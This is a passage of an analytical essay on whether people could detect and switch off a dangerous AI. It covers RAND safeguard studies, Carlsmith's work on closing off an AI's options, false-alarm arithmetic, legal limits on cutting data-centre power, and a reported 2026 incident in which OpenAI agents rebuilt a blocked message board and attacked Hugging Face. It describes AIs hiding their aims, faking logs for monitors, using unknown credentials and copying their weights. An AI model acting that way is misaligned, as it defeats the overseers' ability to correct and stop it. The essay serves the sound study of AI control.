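Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a global cutoff almost impossible, is more hopeful about barriers. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) hypothesize that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible. They reject the idea that a superintelligence would be almost omnipotent. They argue that it would still be bound by the limits of computational complexity (the number of steps a problem takes to solve), information theory and physics, and that engineers can build defences on those limits.

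They illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. At first AIvan can find encryption keys stored on a computer, so the defenders move the keys offline. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, up to inventing new physics, the defenders add Faraday shielding, then encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and finally a one-time pad.

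The one-time pad is the clearest example of a limit on any intelligence. Suppose the message is a four-letter word. Alice shifts each letter through the alphabet by a random number of places, and Bob, who has the same list of four numbers, shifts them back. AIvan intercepts the scrambled letters. One list of numbers would turn them into STOP, another would turn them into FIRE, and all lists are equally likely, so AIvan learns only the length of the message, however long it thinks.

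Ordinary encryption gives a weaker guarantee than the one-time pad. A machine trying a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years to try every 256-bit key, but a superintelligence might discover a faster method. No such method exists for the one-time pad, provided that the numbers are truly random, Alice and Bob never reuse them, and nobody else sees the list.

Somebody has to keep that list, and AIvan could try to persuade them to hand it over. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposing the attempt. Defenders can also divide a secret so that several people have to cooperate to recover it. Suppose five people are needed and AIvan has a 50 per cent chance of persuading each of them, independently. It would then persuade all five about 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, it would succeed about 77 per cent of the time. The chances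 may not be independent, because an argument that works on one member of a team may work on the rest. These figures are invented, and the real chances for a superintelligence are unknown.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater do not promise perfect containment, but they hope that safeguards might "deny, delay, and expose" malicious actions, since each layer makes an attacker use time, computing power or energy and gives defenders another chance to notice. For the argument about switching off, the delay may therefore matter more than whether the barrier holds. A barrier that failed after a week could still save everybody if people noticed the attempt and used the week well.

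Critics have raised several objections to the RAND proposal. Human attackers have already defeated some of the safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no connection to the internet. Shielding and encryption fail if an AI manipulates the people who operate them. Security also improves through years of repeated testing and repair, and AI might advance faster. Very many things would need protection, including weapons, water supplies, power stations and self-driving cars. Somebody would have to pay for all this, and many decision-makers do not believe in the danger.

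The critics also see an advantage in safeguarding the targets, because this would work against any AI, including one that criminals had deliberately released, and not only against a system confined in a laboratory.

Mathematics can guarantee that Alice and Bob keep their one secret, but no comparable theorem protects a city's water or a human body. Nuclear weapons and lethal viruses obey the laws of physics, so a superintelligence could stay within every limit that Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe and still have the means to kill everyone. Their case is good evidence against omnipotence, but an AI would not need to be omnipotent to cause extinction. They say that the hypothesis still needs to be formally stated and tested, and RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* lists as an open question what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

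### Closing off every path to power

Shortly before he left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered more generally, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), how close people could come to leaving an AI no rogue option with a real chance of success. In his framework, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative one. If no rogue option had a real chance of success, the AI's motives would not matter in preventing this.

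Carlsmith thinks the central obstacle is "superhuman strategies". Some plans for gaining power might be beyond anything people could have thought of, so nobody would have blocked them in advance. Others might look innocent while the AI was carrying them out, so nobody would stop them in time. He finds it extremely plausible that a superintelligence would have such plans.

Defence can be harder than attack even when both sides are equally skilled. Carlsmith imagines one robber trying to steal a painting from a museum and another, just as skilled, hired to protect it. The thief needs only one way in, and the defender may see at once that there are too many to block.

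Withholding abilities from the AI would help with weaker systems. It cannot fully solve the problem with a superintelligence, which is by definition far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, including finding ways to escape. The AI may also work out withheld facts from other things it knows.

Carlsmith therefore expects that securing a superintelligence's environment would take superhuman help, probably from other AI systems. If people could trust those systems, they might build up to a secure environment step by step, but untrustworthy systems might deliberately leave a gap. People can also test the environment by trying to break out of it, but if human experts fail, that is limited evidence that a far more capable AI would fail too.

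He concludes that safety plans deserve "a lot of skepticism" if they require people to cut off a full superintelligence's options without trustworthy help from AI systems better than themselves. He is more optimistic about earlier, weaker systems, whose plans people could at least recognise. People might confine those systems and use them to work out how to give later ones safe motives.

Restricting an AI's options can help even if some remain. Suppose an AI values a successful seizure of power at 100, cooperation at 60 and a failed attempt at 0. It will attempt to seize power if it thinks its chance of success is above 60 per cent. Barriers that lowered this chance from 90 to 40 per cent would deter the AI, though it could still make the attempt. Carlsmith also suggests rewarding AI systems for cooperating, which would raise the value of cooperation. If that value rose to 80 in this example,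 the AI would make the attempt only if it thought its chance of success was above 80 per cent.

This reasoning helps against extinction only if the AI cares about the consequences of failing. An AI that expected its developers to delete or retrain it anyway might see almost no value in cooperating, and then a small chance of success would be enough for it to try.

### What isolation costs

Barriers work best on systems that people might be willing to leave unconnected, but the industry is moving towards connection. Customers pay for agents that send emails, write and run code, buy things and operate other software. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) says that AI agents have attracted particular enthusiasm because they can act on their own, and might supplement or even replace human workers. An air gap would remove most of these products' value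 to customers. Carlsmith accepts that an AI needs some access to the world to deliver its full benefits, which complicates any attempt to close off its options.

This makes isolation an expensive safety tax. A company that kept its best model offline while a rival connected a similar one would lose customers to the rival and do little to reduce the overall danger. Confinement costs a developer less before release, when it has no customers to serve and most needs to know what the model can do. Even then, confinement is not foolproof, and in 2026 several models got out of test environments meant to confine them.

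Developers can also limit access without removing it. An agent that books travel needs a payment system and a few websites, but not the controls of a power station or permission to rent servers. Narrow permissions are much less burdensome than an air gap, and they reduce the damage from accidents and from systems of modest ability. They give less protection against a superintelligence, which could use any channel that reaches people. They are also harder to define for more general work. An agent that runs a company's computers, or does research on better AI, needs access to many of the things developers most want to keep from it.

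## Whether people would notice the danger and decide to act

If barriers can only delay a dangerous system, people have to use the delay. Premise 3 is that they would recognise the danger and decide to act before the harm became irreversible. Pessimists expect a capable system to hide its aims, and people who do see the danger to hesitate. Optimists answer that an AI would need many steps to cause extinction and people could intervene at any of them.

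### Hidden aims

Yudkowsky and Soares think people would probably notice too late. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI smarter than people would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it could escape its operators' control. The company might not know that its AI had become able to escape. By the time anyone discovered the attempt, the AI could be running on other computers that nobody would turn off.

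Waiting is risky for the AI, though. Suppose it thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of escaping for good if it tries today, and a 90 per cent chance if it waits a year. If there is a 30 per cent chance that its developers will discover its plan or replace it during that year, waiting gives it a 63 per cent chance of escape, so it waits. If the chance of discovery or replacement is 95 per cent, waiting gives it only a 4.5 per cent chance of escape, so it does better to try at once, while it is weak and likely to fail.

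Companies often replace their leading models within months, so an AI with aims of its own might have to act early, and if it failed, people would be warned of the danger. But an AI that expected its successor to share its aims could leave the attempt to the successor, and people would not get that early warning.

Looking inside a model may not reveal its hidden aims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers still understand little of how their systems work. Interpretability tools can also produce explanations that are plausible but wrong.

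### Events that outrun a decision

A system that hid nothing could still act faster than people could decide what to do about it. Wiener made this point about a single machine, and it applies even more strongly to systems that can copy themselves. Suppose a program doubles its number of copies every day. Starting from one copy, it has about 1,000 after ten days and about a million after twenty. If people notice it at 1,000 copies, they will have to deal with about 4,000 if they take two days to agree on a response, and about a million if they take ten.

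An AI's abilities might grow in a similar way. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would become better at improving itself, and so could soon become far more intelligent than people. Nobody knows whether progress would accelerate like that. If it did, a system that a company had tested and judged too weak to be dangerous could become dangerous before the company had finished discussing the results.

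Companies and governments can decide faster if they agree in advance on what would justify a shutdown and who may order one, though experts would probably still disagree about an unfamiliar warning sign.

### Reasons to leave a dangerous system running

People may also see the danger in time and still leave the AI system running. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. A company can profit from running a system even when shutting it down would be better for the world.

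Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an alarm is real, a real disaster would cost the world $100 billion, and a week's shutdown would cost the company $700 million. The expected harm from leaving the system on is $1 billion, so the shutdown is worth its cost. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $100 million, and it would expect to save money by leaving the system on. If the disaster were extinction, the company's interests would be closer to everyone else's because its executives would die too, but they would have to take that possibility seriously.

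Customers may also resist a shutdown. Once hospitals, banks and power companies rely on a system, switching it off causes immediate and certain harm to avert a danger that may be uncertain. Governments face a similar problem with banks that are too big to fail. Climate change is a discouraging precedent. Scientists broadly agree about the danger, but giving up fossil fuels has still been hard because so many livelihoods depend on them, and the danger from AI is much more disputed.

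Swoboda and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might make itself part of power grids, financial networks and communications, so that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. This dependence can also arise without the AI planning it, because businesses and governments are creating it themselves. They could reduce it by keeping older systems in working order and practising without AI, but this costs money every year and seems wasteful until an AI system has to be shut down.

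Some people may oppose a shutdown out of affection, or because they believe the system can suffer. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers. Nobody was claiming that GPT-4o threatened humanity, and a credible threat would have changed many minds. But the episode shows that a chatbot can gain defenders without recruiting them, and a system that actively recruited them could presumably gain more.

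### Many chances to intervene

Optimists think that this account leaves out how much people would have to allow before an AI could kill them all. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their reasoning as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. It grants that superintelligence might be possible and might have goals that conflict with human values. On the way to extinction, however, people would face a series of decisions:

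1. whether to build a superintelligence at all;
2. whether to give up control of the resources it needs;
3. whether to develop a fully automated economy;
4. whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
5. whether to shut it down once it began to pose a threat.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the prospect of a malevolent, tamper-proof computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, expected people to notice the danger and turn the computers off. "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" he asked in 2016. By 2023 he regarded AI as an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious people.

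People's chances of stopping the danger at each of the five points are unlikely to be independent. Whatever led people to build the system, such as competition or a mistaken belief that it was safe, would also make them more likely to trust it with resources and slower to shut it down. If they had an even chance at each point, they would therefore probably fail at all five more often than the roughly 3 per cent of the time expected if the chances were independent.

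People may also make some of these decisions without realizing it. An economy becomes automated one warehouse and one office at a time, and no single step seems to make the change irreversible.

Blake Richards and his co-authors offer another reason for optimism. They argue that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because it would need people to supply its electricity and computer chips, much as people need plants to produce oxygen. This is a good reason to expect no early attack. But a hostile superintelligence might also behave well for as long as it needed human help, so people might see the least reason to stop it while it was easiest to stop.

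Swoboda and colleagues reject every checkpoint after superintelligence exists. They argue that such a system would, by definition, greatly exceed people at planning and persuasion, so it could get resources without their consent, get weapons by hacking, and prepare for attempts to shut it down. They infer these abilities from the definition rather than from evidence. The inference is more convincing for persuasion than for chips and electricity, which require factories and power stations however clever the planner is.

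They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and cooperate to avoid building it. New abilities have appeared in models without warning, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risks. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

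The argument is right that people will have chances to prevent a catastrophe, and Swoboda and colleagues agree. But it does not follow that people will take those chances.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

RAND researchers have examined how much an AI would have to do to cause extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer describes working on this with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

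They concluded that nuclear war would probably not be enough, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads. There are too many people, spread too widely, and some would survive the nuclear winter. A pandemic could come closer, but a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore also have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The team also thought that an AI could make the planet uninhabitable by releasing huge amounts of industrial greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, if it evaded international monitoring.

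Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need for any of this:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people once society had begun to collapse.

He concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

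How much time people would have to notice and act depends on the method the AI used. Producing enough greenhouse gases to cause human extinction would presumably take years and many factories, so there is a good chance someone would notice. An engineered disease might spread widely before anyone fell ill, and any survivors would have to stop the AI without most of the governments, engineers and communications needed to shut it down.

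The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the study measures the wrong thing. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. On this view, people have to act before they lose control, and how long the killing would take afterwards matters little.

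The comparison does show that few deaths may be enough to force a surrender. But the Germans had an army in the Netherlands, and an AI would need some equivalent means of coercion, which people might notice it acquiring. Allied armies also drove the Germans out within five years, whereas humanity could not count on outside help. Vermeer's study is therefore much more reassuring about a sudden massacre than about a takeover that leaves most people alive at first.

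### Why oversight has to keep working

Stopping one dangerous system would not end the danger if companies went on to build others. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the long term and describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If extremely powerful systems did appear, their goals might not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any whose goals would. The philosophers call this last possibility oversight, and one of their examples is a shutdown button.

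They treat the four as layers of protection, all of which must fail for humanity to be destroyed. Oversight is needed only after the other three have failed, so it has to work against systems that are extremely powerful and hostile.

Cappelen and his colleagues doubt that oversight could work for long, because every method depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor, a lie detector for AI or the switch itself. Even a small risk of failure adds up over many crises. If people stop a dangerous system 99 per cent of the time, and face 100 such crises with independent outcomes, their chance of succeeding every time is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting through all 100, they would have to fail in no more than about one crisis in 950.

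The result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk stays the same from one crisis to the next. If people learned from each crisis and halved the chance of failure every time, starting from 1 per cent, they would have about a 98 per cent chance of surviving every crisis, however many there were. AI systems might help people reduce the risk that quickly.

The philosophers instead expect safety to improve unevenly, with the old methods failing for a time after each new ability appears. If 90 of the 100 crises carry no risk, but the other ten follow unforeseen advances and each carry a 20 per cent risk, the chance of surviving all ten is about 11 per cent.

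Cappelen and his colleagues also set a high standard for survival. They consider a period of thousands of years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures. Someone who only hopes shutdown will protect people for a few decades, while researchers learn to build trustworthy systems, needs it to work far fewer times. Cappelen and his colleagues reply that success creates new danger, because researchers keep making AI systems more powerful while the current ones stay under control, and may accept slightly less control in return for much more power.

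A safety measure that works can also hide the need for a larger response. The philosophers imagine one that stops an AI just before it destroys a small city. Because the city survives, nobody stops the development of more capable systems. Some years later, a stronger system gets past the same safety measure and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, the shock might have led to a ban.

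Disasters sometimes turn people against a technology. The loss of the Hindenburg ended passenger travel by airship, and the accident at Three Mile Island, which injured nobody, did lasting damage to nuclear power in the United States. But cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. Cappelen and his colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and no small adjustment would have prevented it. Near misses might be enough to prompt a ban, in which case people would not have to choose between preventing accidents and learning from them.

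### False alarms

People overseeing AI also have to avoid shutting down valuable systems needlessly, or they will soon become reluctant to do it again. Real emergencies are likely to be rare, and even a good detector of rare events produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a system is dangerous on 1 day in 100,000. An alarm goes off on half of the dangerous days, and on 1 safe day in 10,000. In a million days of operation, there would be these numbers of days and alarms:

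| | Days | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 5 |
| Safe | 999,990 | about 100 |

Only about 1 alarm in 21 would be real. A single system would set off an alarm about once every 26 years, but an organisation watching 1,000 such systems would get one about every ten days, and its staff might well work through 20 false alarms before the first real one.

An operator who cared only about expected harm should still stop the system at every alarm if a real emergency would do more than 21 times as much damage as a needless shutdown. Extinction would do far more damage than that. Briefly shutting down one system does little harm, so the operator could stop it first and investigate afterwards. But after a run of false alarms, few leaders would shut down everything their country depends on for a 5 per cent chance that the latest alarm was real.

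If a second, independent check confirmed nine in ten of the real alarms and only one in a hundred of the false ones, 4.5 real alarms and 1 false alarm would remain, so about four in five would be real. But the check takes time, and the alarm and the check together would miss more than half of the dangerous days.

These figures also assume that the dangerous system does nothing to avoid detection. If it hid well enough to set off the alarm on only 1 in 20 of its dangerous days, about 1 alarm in 200 would be real. People would then miss more emergencies and have less reason to believe the alarms they did get.

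### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI had to stop dangerous behaviour by its own agents, which had turned a storage system into an unauthorised message board while taking part in tests of hacking ability. OpenAI found the board after an outage, cleared it and fixed the flaw the agents had exploited. It believed the problem was solved and resumed training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Two days later the agents had rebuilt the board by a different route.

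They then broke into Hugging Face's systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), except those of the attack itself, which Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf gave to Reuters.

| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
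| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents may have been the attackers |
| 23 | OpenAI staff report that they have shut down all work with the family of research models involved |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 | OpenAI shuts down another version from the same family, which it had found after the 23rd |

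OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents, and another nine to shut down the last version it found. On 17 July its staff were asking the victim about the attack without knowing that their own company was responsible. Security Affairs quotes Reuters as reporting that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

The research institute METR counted about 700 agents that directly attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI conceded in its report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

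This supports those who doubt that people would notice the danger. The agents were far from superintelligent, and METR found that they were trying to get past a test, not preparing a takeover. If a leading company could overlook hundreds of them for days, it might well overlook a system that was better at hiding. The early repair also fits what Cappelen and his colleagues expect, since OpenAI fixed the problem it could see and then continued the work that had caused it.

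Optimists can point out that people did notice and that nobody died. Hugging Face dealt with the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI stopped the tests and cut the agents' connections within about a day of understanding what was happening. A nine-day delay is also a poor measure of how people would respond to an attempt at extinction, which would be harder to mistake for an ordinary crime once people began to die.

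The public knows less about OpenAI's response than about the attack. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what OpenAI noticed after that, and how fast it acted, therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself.

### Whether companies take models offline

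Yudkowsky and Soares accused AI companies of explaining away warning signs. They wrote that when companies saw AIs planning to steal their own weights, the companies kept the models online and found reasons to dismiss each incident, for example that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived.

The charge that companies never stop anything is out of date. In 2026, OpenAI responded by shutting down the research models, moving their weights to restricted storage and removing the copies it had kept elsewhere. Axios reports that in late August the company was still pausing some of its work on models and delaying the release of its next one, Astra.

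But OpenAI gave up relatively little, because neither decision required it to switch off a product that people were already paying for. The main research model was for internal use only, and few employees had access to it, so OpenAI lost research time but no customers by shutting it down. Delaying Astra presumably cost more, because it postponed income, but OpenAI began releasing the model in September.

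OpenAI did have such a product to consider, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it was selling at the time, also took part in the attack. OpenAI says that these agents ran with reduced safeguards, unlike the version available to customers, and its account of the initial response does not mention withdrawing that version. The explanation may well justify leaving the product on sale, since safeguards can make a large difference to what a model does. It also attributes the behaviour to the conditions of the test, as do the reasons that Yudkowsky and Soares complain about.

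Companies have withdrawn deployed models for milder faults. In April 2025, OpenAI removed an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it because the update flattered users excessively. OpenAI restored the previous version, so its customers could keep working. A company that found the same dangerous tendency in every model it sold would have no safe version to restore.

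## Whether a shutdown could reach every running copy

People who decide to stop an AI system still have to reach the machines it is running on. Premise 4 is that a shutdown would reach every running copy and do less harm than it prevents. This is most likely to hold when all the copies are on one operator's machines, less likely when they are at several known sites, and least likely when nobody knows where they are.

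### A ladder of six measures

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes what people in the United States could do about an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. The measures escalate to cutting electrical power, the least precise and most damaging step.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | The developer, or the firm that deployed it | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
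| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, does not answer, or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Force other companies to disconnect the facility from the internet | The companies that carry its traffic or house its machines | Many companies have to act, a single missed route defeats them, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
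| 6. Cut the facility's grid power | The power company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

When one company runs every copy, the first three steps may be enough. Axios reports that companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut down the resources they need. But a company can overlook copies on its own machines, as OpenAI discovered after the attack on Hugging Face.

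Colgan and colleagues see signs that the first two steps could fail. Agents in tests may be able to get around monitoring, and some have obtained and used credentials their operators did not know about. Those credentials would still work after an operator canceled all the ones on its list.

Step 5 is difficult because it has to be complete. If ten routes connect a site to the internet and officials have a 95 per cent chance of closing each one, they have only about a 60 per cent chance of closing them all, assuming the chances are independent.

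People would reach step 6 only after the other steps had failed. Colgan and colleagues say this could happen because the developer was unwilling or unable to act, because the AI had taken over the developer's systems, or because nobody could agree in time that the AI was out of control. It would take bad luck for all of these to happen by chance, but a capable system could cause them deliberately. It could deceive or threaten the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or send them false records that showed nothing wrong.

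Their example is an agent that a mid-sized firm has adapted for hacking and runs on rented machines. The developer of the underlying model controls neither the agent nor the machines, so it cannot carry out step 3. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials under the firm's own billing account. It also begins extracting money disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring detects none of this because the agent feeds it false logs.

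### Cutting the power to a known site

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to such an agent fast enough, even if they knew which building it was running in. If private companies would not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but perhaps not before the agent had copied itself.

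This legal finding matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters. Colgan and colleagues chose to consider a moderately dangerous system because officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. But the danger might still look moderate while cutting the power would work, and officials would then have more reason to follow the usual procedure.

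The federal government can act quickly when the power grid is in trouble. Luke and Harrison (2026) describe a winter storm in January 2026 that left more than a million people without power. Energy secretary Chris Wright authorised two grid operators and the power company Duke Energy to give instructions to data centres. That emergency was about electricity supply, so it does not show that officials could use the same powers against a program running inside a data centre.

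Cutting a data centre's grid connection might not stop its machines, because data centres have backup power to keep their customers' work running during an outage. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. A site with two days' fuel would keep running for two days after losing grid power unless somebody also went in and switched off the generators.

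Some sites may soon rely much less on the grid. According to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines at its sites. The insurance broker Howden estimates that up to 58 per cent of power demand would have to come from alternative sources if data centres kept expanding at the current rate without drawing more from the grid. Officials could try to cut off the gas instead, but that would involve another set of companies and rules.

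Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. For instance, the stalled AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut systems off, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).

The white paper covers only US authority over sites in the United States, and it assumes that the agent could not quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not hold for all agents. They write that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

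A model whose weights fill one terabyte would take about 13 minutes to copy over a connection that carries ten gigabits per second. Even a judge who ruled within the hour would be too late if the agent had somewhere to send the file. If the operator had limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than nine days. Limiting outgoing traffic in advance could therefore do more to keep a system in one place than speeding up court rulings.

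### Why copies are hard to find

Running a model takes much less hardware than training it, because a running copy does not have to repeat the calculations that set its weights.

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion word fragments would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, by a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each fragment. That would occupy 10,000 chips for about 17 days if each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second. Running a copy mainly requires enough memory to hold the weights. At one byte each, they take up 100 gigabytes, which would fit on two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

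The machines that trained this model could therefore run about 5,000 copies of it, and any one of those copies could move to a site with two suitable chips. If each chip used one kilowatt, including cooling, the training site would draw 10 megawatts, which its power company would notice. A single copy would draw two kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. The most capable models are probably larger, and a copy of one may need many more chips, but still a tiny fraction of the hardware that trained it.

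Colgan and colleagues conclude that many more places could run a dangerous system than could have trained it, and that those places are smaller and easier to overlook. A government that closely monitored every large training centre could still miss a copy in an ordinary server room.

Even the largest data centres are hard to track. The Harvard scientist Gianluca Guidi spent two years analysing the electricity use and emissions of 403 very large data centres in the United States, according to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity*. His data end in April 2025, and more than twice as many such sites are now operating. Companies are planning or building about 2,000 more. Guidi says nobody can keep up with the industry's growth.

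Locating the data centres would not be enough to find every copy, because a copy in a large data centre may look like any other customer's program. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the agent uses a billing account that the data centre has already verified. Investigators would have to examine what customers are running, and providers may be unable or unwilling to show them.

Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It suggests that an escaped AI might find refuge in a rogue state's data centre, or work out how to run much smaller and more efficient copies on stolen computers. A refuge abroad would put the AI beyond the reach of an American court even if its location were known. Smaller copies would be harder to find but might be less capable. Today's small models are generally weaker than the largest of the same generation, though a superintelligence might find a way to narrow that gap.

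The need for hardware also helps the searchers. An AI spread over thousands of stolen computers would have to coordinate them over slow connections and replace those that their owners repaired or switched off. To do a lot of computing, it would need many specialised chips, and a sudden rise in their use might reveal it. A copy that only had to survive could avoid this by doing very little, so a search might find the copies doing the most damage but miss a dormant one.

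### Whether models can copy themselves

Copies can end up on unknown machines when people steal or share the weights, and they could also get there if a model copies itself. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, lists autonomous replication among the warning signs that researchers have identified in advanced models. By October 2026, Colgan and colleagues had written that some agents seemed able to transfer rapidly to almost any device.

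Both statements concern an emerging ability, and neither shows that a leading model has spread worldwide against determined opposition, which would require an agent to keep its copies running for weeks while defenders found and removed them. Somani and colleagues also warn that models may behave differently in tests, so test results could overstate or understate what a released model would do.

They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They consider firewalls and malware detection software essential but possibly insufficient. They also found no clear threshold in companies' safety policies for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

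*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely. Participants also favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that retaliated against another country by mistake would probably lose the cooperation it needed to remove copies there.

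An exercise is better evidence of what people would try than of whether it would work, and the designers of this one decided in advance how far the agents had spread. But attribution is a real problem, since OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents.

### An electromagnetic pulse

If a dangerous AI had spread too widely for anyone to find every copy, governments might consider measures that affect all computers at once. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and software built to fight the AI. Vermeer chose them because they might have global reach and because the United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short notice. He left out bombing power stations and data centres because it would be hard to do worldwide.

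A nuclear warhead exploding high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits below. The pulse's electric field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre. At that strength, an antenna one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, enough to ruin small components connected to it. Above a certain size, a bigger bomb hardly strengthens the field.

A single explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would be less than half its maximum strength over most of that area. It would exceed three quarters of the maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer therefore estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States at that strength. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The detonations would also have to be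 spaced out in time, because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long that takes.

Vermeer argues that the plan would be viable only under four assumptions.

1. **The pulse would do enough damage.** A metal building without windows would weaken the field about tenfold, so the 500 volts would become 50. Data centres may have good shielding of this kind, and nobody can find out how well a pulse would work without setting one off.
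2. **The United States would have enough suitable warheads and missiles.** It probably could target one nation's data centres, but a global effect would probably take hundreds of detonations.
3. **The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back.** An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover while people were still without power, computers and telephones.
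4. **Other nuclear powers would not retaliate.** An American attack on other countries' infrastructure would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war, unless their governments knew about the plan and believed the explanation.

He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the attack had to be global. The plan would also be of little use against known sites, because governments could cut the power to a data centre or a whole region with much less harm. To reach unknown sites, governments would have to cover most of the world's land, and even 150 detonations would leave nine tenths of it outside the strongest field.

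### Shutting down the internet

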